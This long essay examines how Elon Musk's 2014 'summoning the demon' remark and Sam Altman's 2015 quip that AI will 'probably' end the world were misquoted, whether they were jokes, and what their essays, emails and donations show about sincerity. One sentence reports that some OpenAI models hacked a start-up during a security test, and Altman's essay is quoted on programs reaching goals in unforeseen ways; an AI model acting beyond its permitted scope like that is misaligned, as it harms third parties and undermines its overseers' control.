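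Changing "the demon" to "the devil" is a slightly worse error. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* misquotes Musk in its headline and again near the top, then quotes the sentence correctly further down the page. "The devil" was presumably just the first wording that came to mind. *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence* (Holley, 2018), published in The Washington Post in April 2018, makes the same error, saying that Musk had compared the adoption of AI to "summoning the devil". The Post had used the right word in 2014, judging by the Fox News story based on its report.

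Replacing "demon" with "devil" encourages readers to think Musk was calling AI malicious, because the devil is a grander and more wicked figure than the demon in his story. The word "adoption" also changes who is at fault. The man with the pentagram summons the demon, so he corresponds to the people who develop AI, but "adoption" includes anyone who starts using a chatbot at work.

Some headline writers went further for fun. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* is plainly a joke, and the article beneath it quotes Musk almost correctly. The Daily Dot's headline has "summoning the demon", but the page's URL contains "satanic ritual", perhaps left over from an earlier headline.

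A subtler change keeps the word "demon" but drops the summoning. The Independent's opening sentence said Musk had described artificial intelligence itself as a "demon", and TechNewsWorld said he had characterized it as a demon that holy water might not subdue. This is a fair inference, because if building AI is like summoning a demon, then the AI is presumably the demon. But Musk's story was about a man who was too sure of his precautions. Without the man, readers will naturally argue about whether AI is really like a frightening creature instead of whether its developers are overconfident. This distorts Musk's point more than changing "demon" to "devil" did.

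### Lost and recovered hedges

The Independent also put "biggest existential threat there is" in quotation marks, but Musk doesn't use that phrase in any of the transcripts. In the one that The Independent printed in its next paragraph, he presents the ranking as a guess and says "probably". The invented quotation omits both qualifications and makes the ranking sound certain.

Musk's remarks on regulation also became stronger as they were repeated. He had said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be "some regulatory oversight". Fox News wrote that he "mulled" it. International Business Times wrote that he called on governments to begin regulating. Salon wrote in *We're summoning the demon* (2014) that he "strongly suggested that there must be strict regulations". All three are paraphrases, so none is a misquotation, but only Fox News's accurately conveys how sure he was.

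Strange did alter the quotation itself. His version starts at "There should be some regulatory oversight" and omits Musk's "I'm increasingly inclined to think" without an ellipsis. The remaining words are all Musk's, but dropping the qualifier makes the sentence firmer than the one he spoke.

Gènéthique, a French bioethics news service, made nearly the opposite mistake. Its English article quotes Musk as saying that he is "more and more inclined to think" there should be "a certain level of supervision", so that "we don't do anything stupid". Somebody seems to have translated his words into French and then back into English. Hardly any of his phrases survived intact, so the article shouldn't have put the result in quotation marks. But it keeps all of Musk's doubts and gives readers a better idea of his opinion than Strange's more literal version does. Because the meaning is intact, the quotation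 would probably pass the *Masson* test.

Later versions of a quotation were sometimes more accurate than earlier ones. The Register's 2014 report had replaced Musk's own leaning with a claim about what scientists increasingly think. Its *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) restored "I'm increasingly inclined to think" and marked a cut with an ellipsis. It also misquoted "we don't do something very foolish" as "we aren't doing something foolish", but this error is trivial by comparison. *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (Leaf, 2017), published nearly three years after the remarks, was more careful than several accounts from the first week. It gave the year and the place, reported only that Musk had suggested AI "might be" the biggest threat, and kept the pentagram and the holy water.

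Altman's hedges have been repeated less accurately. The blog post *Sam Altman quote about AI* (October 2024) quotes him as saying that AI "will most likely" lead to the end of the world, without "probably" or "sort of", and then gives the longer ending about companies "created with serious machine learning". This matches neither Weinberger's version nor the longer one that apparently comes from the recording. Yet the post invites readers to "know the source and context" and cites Business Insider's report with a timestamp of 05:39 Indian time.

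The blog post's account of the context seems to come from Galef's phrase "AI value alignment". The post has "AI's standards alignment", which isn't a term anybody uses and probably results from someone rewording Galef's phrase or running it through a translator. So the post explains what Altman meant partly with a garbled version of a phrase that Galef, not Altman, supplied in 2015.

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* quotes the longer version but replaces "probably" with an ellipsis. The ellipsis discloses the cut, which barely changes the meaning because "most likely" remains. Truthdig then adds a second line, in which Altman predicts that AI will probably kill everyone but that "we're going to turn out a lot of great students" first. It attributes both lines to "some earlier interviews", with no date or place for either, and reports that "the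 audience laughed at this", so a reader can't tell which interview's audience laughed.

### Wrong people, jobs and years

International Business Times named Musk's interviewer as Rafael Reif, the president of MIT. The interviewer was Jaime Peraire, the head of the aeronautics department, as both MIT News and *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* report, though the latter misspells his name "Perarie". Reif addressed the symposium on the day Musk appeared, which may explain the mix-up. The error makes little difference to Musk's "demon" remark. But International Business Times also described the whole session as an 80-minute "one-on-one", omitting the audience member who had asked about AI. A reader would suppose that Musk had made all his comments to the president of a university, perhaps as something he had planned to say.

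Silicon UK combined remarks from two occasions. It reported that Musk had told his interviewer at MIT that he invested in AI companies to keep "an eye on what's going on". ITPro and Digital Trends both describe this explanation as something he had said in the past, and it very probably comes from his CNBC interview in June. The error makes Musk look a little better, because he appears to explain his AI investments in the same session in which he warned about the demon, when he actually left the question about his business plans unanswered.

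In Altman's case, the most common error of this kind is to give him a job he didn't have yet. The headline of TechRadar's June 2026 quote-of-the-day article attributes the line to "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman", though the article explains that he was then head of Y Combinator and that OpenAI was still months away. The article also repeats the photo caption's mistake about Mike Curtis's title. The 2024 blog post gives Altman both jobs at once. The error matters more than writing "President Lincoln" in a story about his boyhood, where the familiar title simply identifies him, because here the job changes the meaning. When Altman said that AI would probably end the world, he was an investor making a forecast about other people's work, and the OpenAI title makes it sound like a confession.

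In August 2026, the French news site Linternaute tried to correct this kind of misreading by telling readers not to take the line literally and to consider when Altman said it. It then wrote that he had only just created OpenAI, which was in fact still six months away. The mistake undermines Linternaute's argument that the remark was less sinister in 2015, when OpenAI was barely starting work, because by its account Altman predicted the end of the world only weeks or months after opening an AI laboratory.

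The translation is a bigger problem. Linternaute's headline has Altman saying, in French, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world "mais nous aurons eu de grandes entreprises", or "but we will have had great companies". The version in the article changes "probably" to "very probably" and keeps the same construction. Both omit Altman's "in the meantime". He was talking about companies that would exist before any catastrophe, but the French has him looking back on them after the end of the world. This comes much closer to offering them as compensation, which is the reading Linternaute was trying to dispel.

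Writing in Russian for a Ukrainian news portal in July 2026, Недилько correctly dated the remark to 2015 but misstated its subject. The article presented it as a frank assessment of the existential threat from "generative algorithms", which today means chatbots and image generators. Altman had talked about AI and machine learning, more than seven years before ChatGPT was released.

A writer can also mislead about the date by leaving it out. In June 2023, Shin opened a list of Altman's worries with the line, introduced only by "once said". The list was headlined as 15 quotations "charting his descent into sleepless panic", and the later entries include his Senate testimony from that May and a blog post from that February. Readers could not tell that the first quotation was eight years old. If they had known, they might have doubted the descent, because the earliest remark, taken at face value,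 is the gloomiest on the list. In 2015 Altman called the end of the world probable, while in 2023 "lights out for all of us" was only his "bad case".

"Once said" was fairer in a headline the following month, when Musk launched xAI. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, contrasted the old remark with the new company. The contrast depends on readers knowing that the remark was old, but not that it was almost nine years old. By 2026 the single remark was being described as one he had repeated for years. Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon*, an article about a podcast clip, claims that Musk "spent years telling the world that building superintelligence was like summoning a demon". He did spend years warning about AI, but he kept changing the comparison. "Superintelligence" was also added later, at least to this sentence, since at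 MIT he said "artificial intelligence".

### The missing half and the missing money

Published articles don't support the claim in Tom's Guide that Altman's line misleads people because they usually share it "without its crucial second half", the part about great companies. Even Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece that uses the line to accuse AI executives of frightening the public, quotes both halves and gives the year.

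| Version | How likely is the end of the world? | Great companies? | Safety money? | Altman's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberger, June 2015 | "probably most likely" | Yes | Yes | Head of Y Combinator |
| Galef, June 2015 | "probably most likely" | Yes | Yes | Head of Y Combinator |
| Shin, June 2023 | "probably most likely" | Yes | No | OpenAI CEO |
| *Sam Altman quote about AI*, October 2024 | "most likely" | Yes | No | Both |
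| TechRadar, June 2026 | "probably most likely" in the headline; "probably, most likely, sort of" in the article | Yes | No | OpenAI CEO in the headline; head of Y Combinator in the article |
| Linternaute, August 2026 | "probablement" in the headline; "très probablement" in the article | Yes | Yes | Founder of a brand-new OpenAI |
| Truthdig, undated | "most likely sort of" | Yes | No | OpenAI CEO |
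| Capital Brief, undated | "probably most likely" | Yes | No | "OpenAI's Sam Altman" |
| Tom's Guide, undated | "probably" in the headline; "probably, most likely, sort of" in the article | Only in the article | No | OpenAI CEO now, Y Combinator then |

The Tom's Guide headline is the only version in the table that omits the companies. It also omits "most likely" and "sort of", although the article below it says the quotation is unchanged.

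This doesn't quite refute the claim. Tom's Guide was describing what people see online, and social media posts are shorter than articles and much harder to survey. Nine articles are also a small sample, and a journalist who writes about a quotation is more likely than most people to look up the rest of it. But there is good reason to expect the second half to survive, because it's the funny part. Many people have said that AI will probably end the world, and Altman's version is worth repeating because of the line about great companies.

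Writers usually leave out the safety money, both the $100 billion proposal and Altman's own investment. Only three of the nine articles include it, and two of those appeared within days of the interview. Weinberger's list made the money easy to omit because it put the remark about the end of the world in one item and the money in the next, so a writer could copy the first item in full and still leave the money out.

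The two omissions push readers in opposite directions. Without the part about great companies, Altman sounds frightened, or at least resigned, as someone who knows about AI and expects it to end the world. Tom's Guide describes people using this short version as proof that "even the people building AI believe catastrophe is inevitable". When the companies are included but the money is left out, he sounds cynical, as if he expects a catastrophe and is looking forward to the investment opportunities. With both included, he sounds neither resigned nor indifferent, though the combination is still strange: he expects a catastrophe, expects good business before it, and wants somebody to spend a vast sum on preventing it.

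Tom's Guide corrected one distortion by including Altman's remark about companies, but left the other in place by omitting his investment in AI safety. It then explained that serious technologists acknowledge the worst case and "actively work to prevent" it. Altman's investment was a concrete example of that work and would have been much better evidence than a general remark about technologists.

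Недилько reports that readers are divided, roughly as one would expect from these two cuts. Many people, she writes, accuse the industry's leaders of excessive cynicism, while others take Altman's words as a sober call for strict safety rules and international supervision. She names none of these readers, so it is impossible to know which version they had seen. The second group also attributes more to Altman than he said, at least in Weinberger's report, where he proposes spending money on research and doesn't mention rules or international supervision.

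Leaving out the $100 billion matters when a writer uses the line to show that Altman didn't care about the danger. The omission isn't unfair in Capital Brief, which complains that AI executives keep telling the public their products could be catastrophic and then seem baffled when the public believes them. Mentioning the money wouldn't weaken that argument and might help it, since the sum suggests that Altman took the danger seriously.

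### Quotes of the day

Both remarks circulated again in the summer of 2026, partly because of quote-of-the-day articles, which take an old line from a famous person and add a few paragraphs of explanation. TechRadar runs a series of these, meant to give "an insight into the minds" of the industry's best-known figures. Keumars Afifi-Sabet wrote the one on Altman in June and the one on Musk at the end of July.

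A good quotation for this purpose has to make sense on its own, come from someone readers already know, and seem to have been right. An old remark works better than a new one because readers can compare it with what has happened since. TechRadar says the soaring valuations of Nvidia, Google and Microsoft confirm part of Altman's "premonition", and Linternaute calls the same line a curious prophecy. The question the speaker was answering and a proposal about research budgets are of little use in this format, because they make the remark look like part of a particular conversation.

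This treatment cut more from Musk's answer than from Altman's. Afifi-Sabet's *With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon* starts the quotation at the mention of the demon and ends it at "Doesn't work out". It omits the audience member's question, Musk's guess about the biggest threat and his request for oversight. Readers learn that he was speaking to students at MIT, but must work out the year from a mention that OpenAI followed a year later. Afifi-Sabet then explains that Musk thought there would be few ways to control an advanced AI and that any attempt would be "futile".

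The pentagram story alone could be read that way. The request for oversight counts against that reading, but the article omits it, so readers have no reason to question the explanation. The article then mentions *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligent AI at all. This makes Musk look like an early supporter of the book's conclusion, although at MIT he had only tentatively recommended some oversight.

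TechRadar ran Altman's line in June, using a recent Financial Times chart as the occasion. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test. That news came too late to have started the revival, but it may well have given people a reason to keep sharing both quotations.

By then, both men had said newer things about AI. Недилько notes that Altman, long sceptical of slowing AI down, now thought the release of the most powerful models might have to be rationed. Musk had moved the other way. In an interview with The Economist recorded the day before OpenAI's disclosure, he said that he was still concerned about the risks but that the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all", as MyJoyOnline reported. His advice was to "enjoy the ride". Someone who read only the demon quotation that month would have thought he believed almost the opposite.

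## Can a reader tell from printed words whether a speaker was joking?

Writers who repeat Altman's line usually tell readers how he meant it. One says he was joking, another says he was partly joking, and a third says he wasn't making a forecast. Readers can check these claims only against the twenty or thirty words in print. Those words show that the remark is structured like a joke, with a grim opening and a cheerful turn, but they are much weaker evidence of whether Altman believed it.

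### What print leaves out

A speaker can mark a joke with a pause, a change of voice, a raised eyebrow or a laugh, but transcripts normally leave these out. Suppose Altman said that AI would lead to the end of the world, paused, glanced at his interviewer, and then added in a brighter voice that there would be great companies. He would sound like a comedian delivering a joke. If he instead said both halves at the same speed, searching for words, he would sound as if he were thinking aloud, but the transcript would be the same.

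Even the punctuation in Altman's spoken remark is a guess by whoever transcribed it. Weinberger put a comma before "but in the meantime", which takes the reader straight to the punchline. The longer version in TechRadar has a full stop there, so the reader first sees the end of the world as a separate statement.

Hearing the remark would help, but there is no standard joking voice. In *Verbal irony in the wild*, Gregory Bryant takes examples of irony from recordings of spontaneous conversation. He describes speakers using laughter and contrasts in prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech), and stresses that their delivery varies enormously. Listeners may also need the surrounding speech to notice a contrast. If Altman lowered his voice when he mentioned the end of the world, for example, only someone who had heard the preceding sentences could tell. A ten-second clip can therefore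 lose some of the tone too, though far less than a transcript does.

### Sarcasm by email

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), by Justin Kruger and colleagues, reports five experiments on how much meaning people miss when they have only the text. In the best known, students sent one another short statements on everyday subjects, some sarcastic and some serious, by email or by voice. The senders predicted how often the recipient would correctly tell the sarcastic statements from the serious ones.

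| | By voice | By email |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the senders expected | about 78% | about 78% |
| Accuracy the listeners or readers achieved | about 73% | about 56% |

The people reading email did little better than the 50 percent they would have got right by guessing. The senders had expected email to work as well as speech. The readers were also overconfident, and thought they had got about 90 percent right.

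*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) attributes the senders' mistake to how hard people find it to set aside their own perspective. Someone who types a sarcastic sentence "hears" it sarcastically and forgets that the reader doesn't. Two of the experiments tested this explanation. In one, some senders first read their sarcastic messages aloud in a serious tone and their serious messages in a sarcastic tone, which reduced their overconfidence. In the other, people emailed jokes and predicted how funny their readers would find them. Those who had watched the jokes performed on television overestimated by more.

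Weinberger was in the position of those last senders. He had heard Altman deliver the line, and he presumably still heard Altman's voice when he typed it up. If it was obvious in the room whether Altman was joking or serious, Weinberger may not have noticed that his readers would need to be told, so his silence about the tone is poor evidence either way.

Other researchers have since found similar overconfidence. *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger (2016), describes three experiments on emotion in email more generally, which varied the amount of context and whether the readers were friends or strangers. Writers and readers were both more confident than their accuracy justified. Writers expected friends to understand them better than strangers would, but the friends did no better. This matters here because people who have followed Altman or Musk for years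 may feel that they know when he is joking.

This study was related to Kruger's but did not repeat it exactly. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, an online register of attempts to repeat published research, covers 137 studies from the journal that published Kruger's 2005 paper, but not that paper. The evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 56 percent from, say, 62, but the general finding is more secure.

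### From emails to interviews

A quoted interview differs from these emails. The experiment required senders to pick a tone, so every answer was right or wrong, but Altman could have been half serious. Sarcasm is also a special case, since a sarcastic speaker usually means something close to the opposite of the words. Altman could have been joking about the end of the world without thinking the world was safe.

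Newspaper readers also have some advantages over the students. They know who is speaking, and a good article describes the occasion and includes some of the speaker's other remarks. An experiment with radio talk shows suggests that this helps a good deal. Researchers took spontaneous on-air remarks, some ironic and some not, and presented them as text or sound, with or without a written description of the context. People who read the remarks without context rated the ironic ones no more ironic than the others. People who heard the remarks could tell them apart, and so could those given a context that pointed towards irony.

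Context can therefore partly replace tone of voice in showing whether a speaker was joking. A full account of an interview gives readers that context, which is lost when a quotation is printed alone over a photo of the speaker.

In email, emoticons can partly substitute for tone of voice. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* quotes Thompson and Filik, two psychologists who studied sarcasm in writing, as concluding that an emoticon can signal sarcasm faster than extra words can. A journalist who writes "he joked", or puts "laughs" in brackets after a quotation, gives readers similar help. But the sender of an email knows what they meant by the emoticon, while a journalist who adds "he joked" eleven years later, without having been there, has only the same printed words as other readers.

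### Joking and meaning it

People often joke and mean what they say at the same time, so "Was he joking or did he mean it?" is a bad question. A surgeon might joke before an operation that he hopes he remembers which leg it is, and he really does hope so. The humour is in his manner, or in his choice to speak lightly about something terrible, and it doesn't make what he says insincere.

Exaggeration is a little different, because the speaker usually means a weaker version of the claim and leaves the listener to work out how much weaker. Someone who says the office printer will be the death of her doesn't expect to die, but she does think the printer is bad. A listener who concludes that she has no complaint makes a worse mistake than one who takes the death a bit too literally.

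A joke can also protect the person who makes it. In *Negotiating the Serious Import of Humor* (1969), the sociologist Joan Emerson, who studied joking between hospital patients and staff, argued that people use jokes to raise subjects such as death that they would hesitate to raise directly. Because a joke officially doesn't count, the listener can take up the serious subject or just laugh, and a speaker who causes offence can say it was only a joke.

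*The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) analyses the same kind of protection with the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer. If he offers money outright, an honest officer will arrest him. If he wonders aloud whether they could settle the matter on the spot, a corrupt officer will understand, and an honest one will find it hard to prove attempted bribery. The driver is serious about the offer, but he has worded it so that he can deny making it.

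So a remark that its speaker could pass off as a joke may still be sincere. But being deniable doesn't show that it was sincere, since an idle joke is just as easy to disown. The speaker also may not have planned to make it deniable. The driver chooses his words with the policeman in mind, whereas a man talking off the cuff on a stage may only notice afterwards that he could claim to have been joking.

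### The verdicts on Altman

TechRadar says that Altman "joked about the vast breadth of outcomes" that AI might bring. The article names the event and the interviewer but describes no laugh, smile or pause, so the only evidence it gives for "joked" is the quotation itself. The quotation is reasonable evidence of humour, but readers can't tell from it how much of the prediction he believed.

Shin's judgement in Fortune, "at least partially in jest", is more careful. But Shin then contrasts the jest with the "real worry" that Altman often expresses, though a joke can also express real worry. One of the later remarks on the same list gives a clearer signal that the speaker was serious. Altman told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", and broke off mid-sentence to add that he thought this was important to say. That aside survives in print and makes it hard to claim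 later that he was joking, whereas the 2015 line includes no such statement.

Tom's Guide instead makes a claim about what Altman was doing with the sentence, whatever his tone. "This wasn't a forecast," it says, but an acknowledgment that powerful technologies bring both benefits and responsibilities. As evidence, it offers that he spoke in 2015, long before ChatGPT, and that he went on to mention great companies.

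Neither point supports the conclusion. A prediction is still a prediction if it was made early or came with another one about companies. Altman said what AI "will" do and how likely it was, which is how people ordinarily make forecasts. Tom's Guide doesn't argue that he was exaggerating and didn't stand behind the "probably", though one could. It suggests instead that remarks of this kind come close to saying that a technology "deserves careful oversight". Altman may well have held that sensible opinion, but his sentence doesn't express it.

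Capital Brief, by contrast, takes Altman at his word, much as Galef did in 2015. It presents the line as an example of him being "especially candid".

None of these writers cites anything about Altman's delivery, so their disagreement comes down to how they read the same words. Four readings seem possible:

- He was mocking people who fear AI, and thought the danger was silly.
- He was exaggerating. He thought there was a serious risk, but not that disaster was more likely than not.
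- He believed what he said, and made a joke of it because it was grim.
- He was trying the idea out in a form that he could take back.

The first interpretation is the hardest to defend, because in the same interview he recommended spending heavily on AI safety. The hedges count slightly against the second, since people who exaggerate usually say "definitely" or "certainly" and seldom add "probably, most likely, sort of". But piling up hedges before predicting the apocalypse is quite funny, and he may have done it on purpose. The fourth is compatible with either the second or the third, but it would need evidence about his motives that nobody has produced.

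That leaves exaggeration and gallows humour, and a reader can't tell from the printed words which it was. The answer makes a large difference to what probability Altman would have put on catastrophe, but on either reading he thought the danger was real, so it is wrong to dismiss the remark as only a joke.

### Why Musk is easier to read

Musk's sentence about the demon is more lurid than anything Altman said, but there is less doubt about how he meant it. The demon illustrated a claim he had just made in plain language. He had said that people should be very careful with AI, and that he was coming round to the idea of national and international oversight. A reader who took the demon as irony would have to take the call for regulation as irony too, and nothing in its wording suggests he was joking.

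Observers at MIT reported that the speaker looked serious, but a reader would probably conclude that from the transcript alone. One would expect this from the radio experiment, since the neighbouring sentences provide the cues that are lost without the voice.

The pentagram story still got a laugh, and the HAL 9000 joke that followed gave Musk the kind of chance Emerson describes to let the whole subject pass as fun, but he didn't take it. Nobody can tell from print whether Altman had a similar chance or whether he took it.

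## Did Altman and Musk believe what they said?

Altman's writing and actions in 2015 help show whether his remark was exaggeration or gallows humour. Musk's words at MIT were less ambiguous, but a speaker can sound grave without meaning it, so his writing and actions need checking too.

### What a quip is worth as evidence

Some people would say such things without believing them, for a laugh or for attention, so neither remark is proof of sincerity. People who cite either one as proof usually assume that nobody would do this. How strongly such a remark suggests sincerity depends on how much more often worried people make it than people who aren't worried.

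Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 technology executives are worried, meaning they think AI could well cause a catastrophe. If 20 of the worried executives and 10 of the others joke on stage about AI ending the world, then 20 of the 30 who make the joke are worried. A listener who initially thought a given executive was 50 percent likely to be worried should raise that to about 67 percent after hearing him make the joke.

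The answer depends only on the ratio, so it would be the same if two worried executives and one unworried one had made the joke. Worried executives are twice as likely to make it, so the odds that the speaker is worried double from 1:1 to 2:1. Statisticians call this factor of two a likelihood ratio.

The joke is therefore evidence of worry, but one in three of the people who make it don't mean it. Actions that take money or time, or that put a reputation at risk, should count for more, because unworried people seldom have a reason to take them. Suppose, to use another invented number, that a worried executive is ten times as likely as an unworried one to give a large sum to AI safety research.

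| Belief beforehand that he is worried | After the joke (twice as likely) | After the gift (ten times as likely) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

It would be a mistake to multiply in each new piece of evidence as if it were independent of the rest. A man who wrote an alarming essay only to seem worried would probably make alarming jokes too, so anyone who has already considered the essay learns little from the joke.

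The table also shows that critics of the sincerity argument have to establish that an unworried executive had as much reason to sound alarmed as a worried one. In that case, the ratio would be one, and the listener who started at 50 percent should stay there.

### Altman's two essays

Altman published a two-part essay on his blog in February and March 2015, about three months before the Airbnb conference. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that the development of superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ...". Like Musk at MIT, he was ranking threats. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he put AI first because a virus was unlikely to kill everyone and AI could.

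Altman thought that if AI wiped out humanity, it would most likely do so without malice, in what Dewey called extinction by side-effect. He wrote that people wash their hands to keep bacteria from getting in the way of their plans, and wish the bacteria no ill. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

Altman's essays help clarify his June remark. "In the meantime" very probably meant a long time, since he found it hard to have a strong opinion about whether such machines were "ten or one hundred years away". He probably meant "the end of the world" literally, since he had been writing about human extinction. "Probably" is the hardest word to check because he gave no percentage in the essays. But he asked how people could survive the development of such a machine and answered, "It may not be possible." He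 also thought somebody would very likely build one eventually. The following week, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that such a machine might solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case".

Someone who thinks the machine is coming and that a good outcome isn't the default is close to saying that AI will probably end the world. "It may not be possible" is still weaker than "probably", so Altman may have been exaggerating a little in June. But the essays make it considerably more likely that he was joking about something he believed.

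They also show that Altman joked about extinction even when he had time to choose his words. One of his "top 4 favorite explanations" for why humanity has seen no sign of aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, was that living creatures always end up building machines that destroy them. He wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species and disappear, then in some sense "this is the system working as designed", though as a human he felt "we should fight it". The tone is very similar to that of his remark about great companies, though the essay argues at length for being afraid.

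The second part is about what governments should do. Altman wanted a new agency to look for groups training a powerful machine, and he wanted companies working on one to show regulators periodically what it could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers with no outside connection, get human approval each time the software improved itself, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research.

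This was a somewhat awkward position for a start-up investor who said in the same essay that he believed technology was often over-regulated. He also admitted that his proposals weren't nearly specific enough and doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. But the awkwardness was limited, because he wanted "minimal drag on innovation" and nobody was about to pass such a law.

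Altman was not alone in saying this. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the second essay that week, and the word "bandwagon" is fair. Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had already spoken, so a technology executive could worry about AI in public without seeming a crank, and might even gain by it. Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts, especially Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They also included Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the dangers of AI for years. Having such readers suggests that Altman took trouble over the subject, though he may also have wanted their good opinion.

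### The email to Musk

On 25 May 2015, ten days before the conference, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking a lot about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Altman's message, which came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

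This is better evidence than the joke in one respect, because Altman had no audience to entertain. People don't usually wonder whether humanity can be stopped from developing something they think is harmless, and Altman treated the danger as common ground and went straight to what to do about it.

Musk's lawyers, by contrast, allege in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) that Altman "feigned altruism" and courted Musk by pretending to share his fears, because he wanted Musk's money and his help in recruiting scientists. They say Altman began in early March 2015, the month of his second essay, by asking Musk to help draft an open letter to the United States government in favour of regulating AI. People who quote both men as sincere in their warnings about AI therefore have to account for Musk's accusation that Altman was pretending.

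These are allegations by an opponent in a lawsuit, and the email doesn't settle whether they are true. Although it was private, it was addressed to Musk, so Altman could have been sincere or could have written what he knew Musk liked to hear. The surviving emails from that spring and summer are all between Altman and Musk, whom he allegedly deceived, so they can't show whether he spoke differently to others. A message to somebody with no money to give and no interest in AI risk would be a much better test.

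The complaint also misquotes the email slightly. It quotes Altman as writing "If it's going to happen", but the archive and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both have "If it's going to happen anyway". Without "anyway", he sounds a little less reluctant. But the complaint includes his previous sentence, which says that AI almost certainly can't be stopped, so a fair reader would still understand his point.

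A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back the letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, since more people might then support it. The delay may have been sensible tactics, but it also meant that Altman would become an AI developer before he called for regulation to restrain AI developers.

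The lawyers' charge conflates altruism, which is a motive, with worry, which is a belief about what AI might do. Someone can be quite sure that a technology is dangerous and still want to control it or get rich from it. Even if Musk's lawyers could prove that Altman was acting selfishly in May 2015, that wouldn't show he thought AI was safe.

### Musk and DeepMind

Musk's concern goes back further. Berlinski's *The MechaHitler Reich, Part II* follows Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson in tracing it to 2012 and to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the British AI company DeepMind. Hassabis told Musk that his plan to settle Mars would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. According to Benzinga, which relays a 2023 New York Times account, Musk was speechless and soon invested in DeepMind.

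Musk seems to have taken seriously the point that AI could follow people to Mars. In a June 2014 interview with CNBC, when a presenter suggested that people could escape there, he replied that the AI would chase them "pretty quickly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that in August he told his Twitter followers that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", and recommended Bostrom's book and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which is about how AI might end the human era.

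The DeepMind shares are harder to interpret, because an investor with no fears about AI might also have bought them. Musk told CNBC that he bought them to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Fortune (2017) accepted this and wrote that worry drove him to invest. His reason is plausible, since investors hear things that outsiders don't. But his money also helped a company build the technology he feared. And he gave this explanation after Google had bought DeepMind, presumably at a good price for its early investors, when he had nothing to lose by saying he hadn't cared about the profit.

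Musk's response to the sale of DeepMind is somewhat better evidence. The *Second Amended Complaint* says he tried to stop the sale when he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy the company, and Benzinga adds that he bid for it himself. Afterwards, by his lawyers' account, he held dinners to discuss AI safety and raised the subject with President Obama in 2015. An investor who only wanted a profit would have welcomed Google's offer, but someone who wanted to own the leading AI company would have tried to outbid Google whether or not he feared AI.

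Musk's own recollections are not much help here. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in April 2026 that his concerns had crystallized at a 2015 meeting where Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. His concerns may have hardened at that meeting, but he had already talked about the demon at MIT the year before. The quarrel with Page also made a better story to tell a jury, eleven years later, about why OpenAI exists, so what Musk said and did in 2014 is safer evidence of what he thought at the time.

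### The ten million dollars

On 15 January 2015, less than three months after the MIT talk, the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk was giving it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the statement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

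Musk also tweeted, "It's all fun and games until someone loses an I", as Space Daily's *Elon Musk Donates 10 Mln to Keep Artificial Intelligence Human Friendly* (2015) reported. He donated $10 million to help keep AI friendly to humans the same day, but anyone who saw only the tweet might think he was making fun of the subject. This is the clearest case of either man joking about AI with a serious purpose.

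A pledge is weaker evidence of belief than a payment, and Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, called Musk's donation a pledge. But the Future of Life Institute soon began to award grants from it. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes a first round with about $6 million of Musk's money, to be spent at $2 million a year for three years. Nearly 300 teams applied. There were more good proposals than Musk's share would cover, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the institute chose 37 projects. One aimed to get AI systems to explain their decisions to people, and several others were about how a machine could learn what humans want. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were to share £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

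The gift is stronger evidence than the DeepMind shares that Musk believed what he said, because he couldn't sell it later and got no stake in the research. Most of the money was to go to technical work on AI, as CSER (2015) noted, with the rest for law, economics, ethics and policy. His choice to fund this work over a more popular cause also suggests that he was worried about AI.

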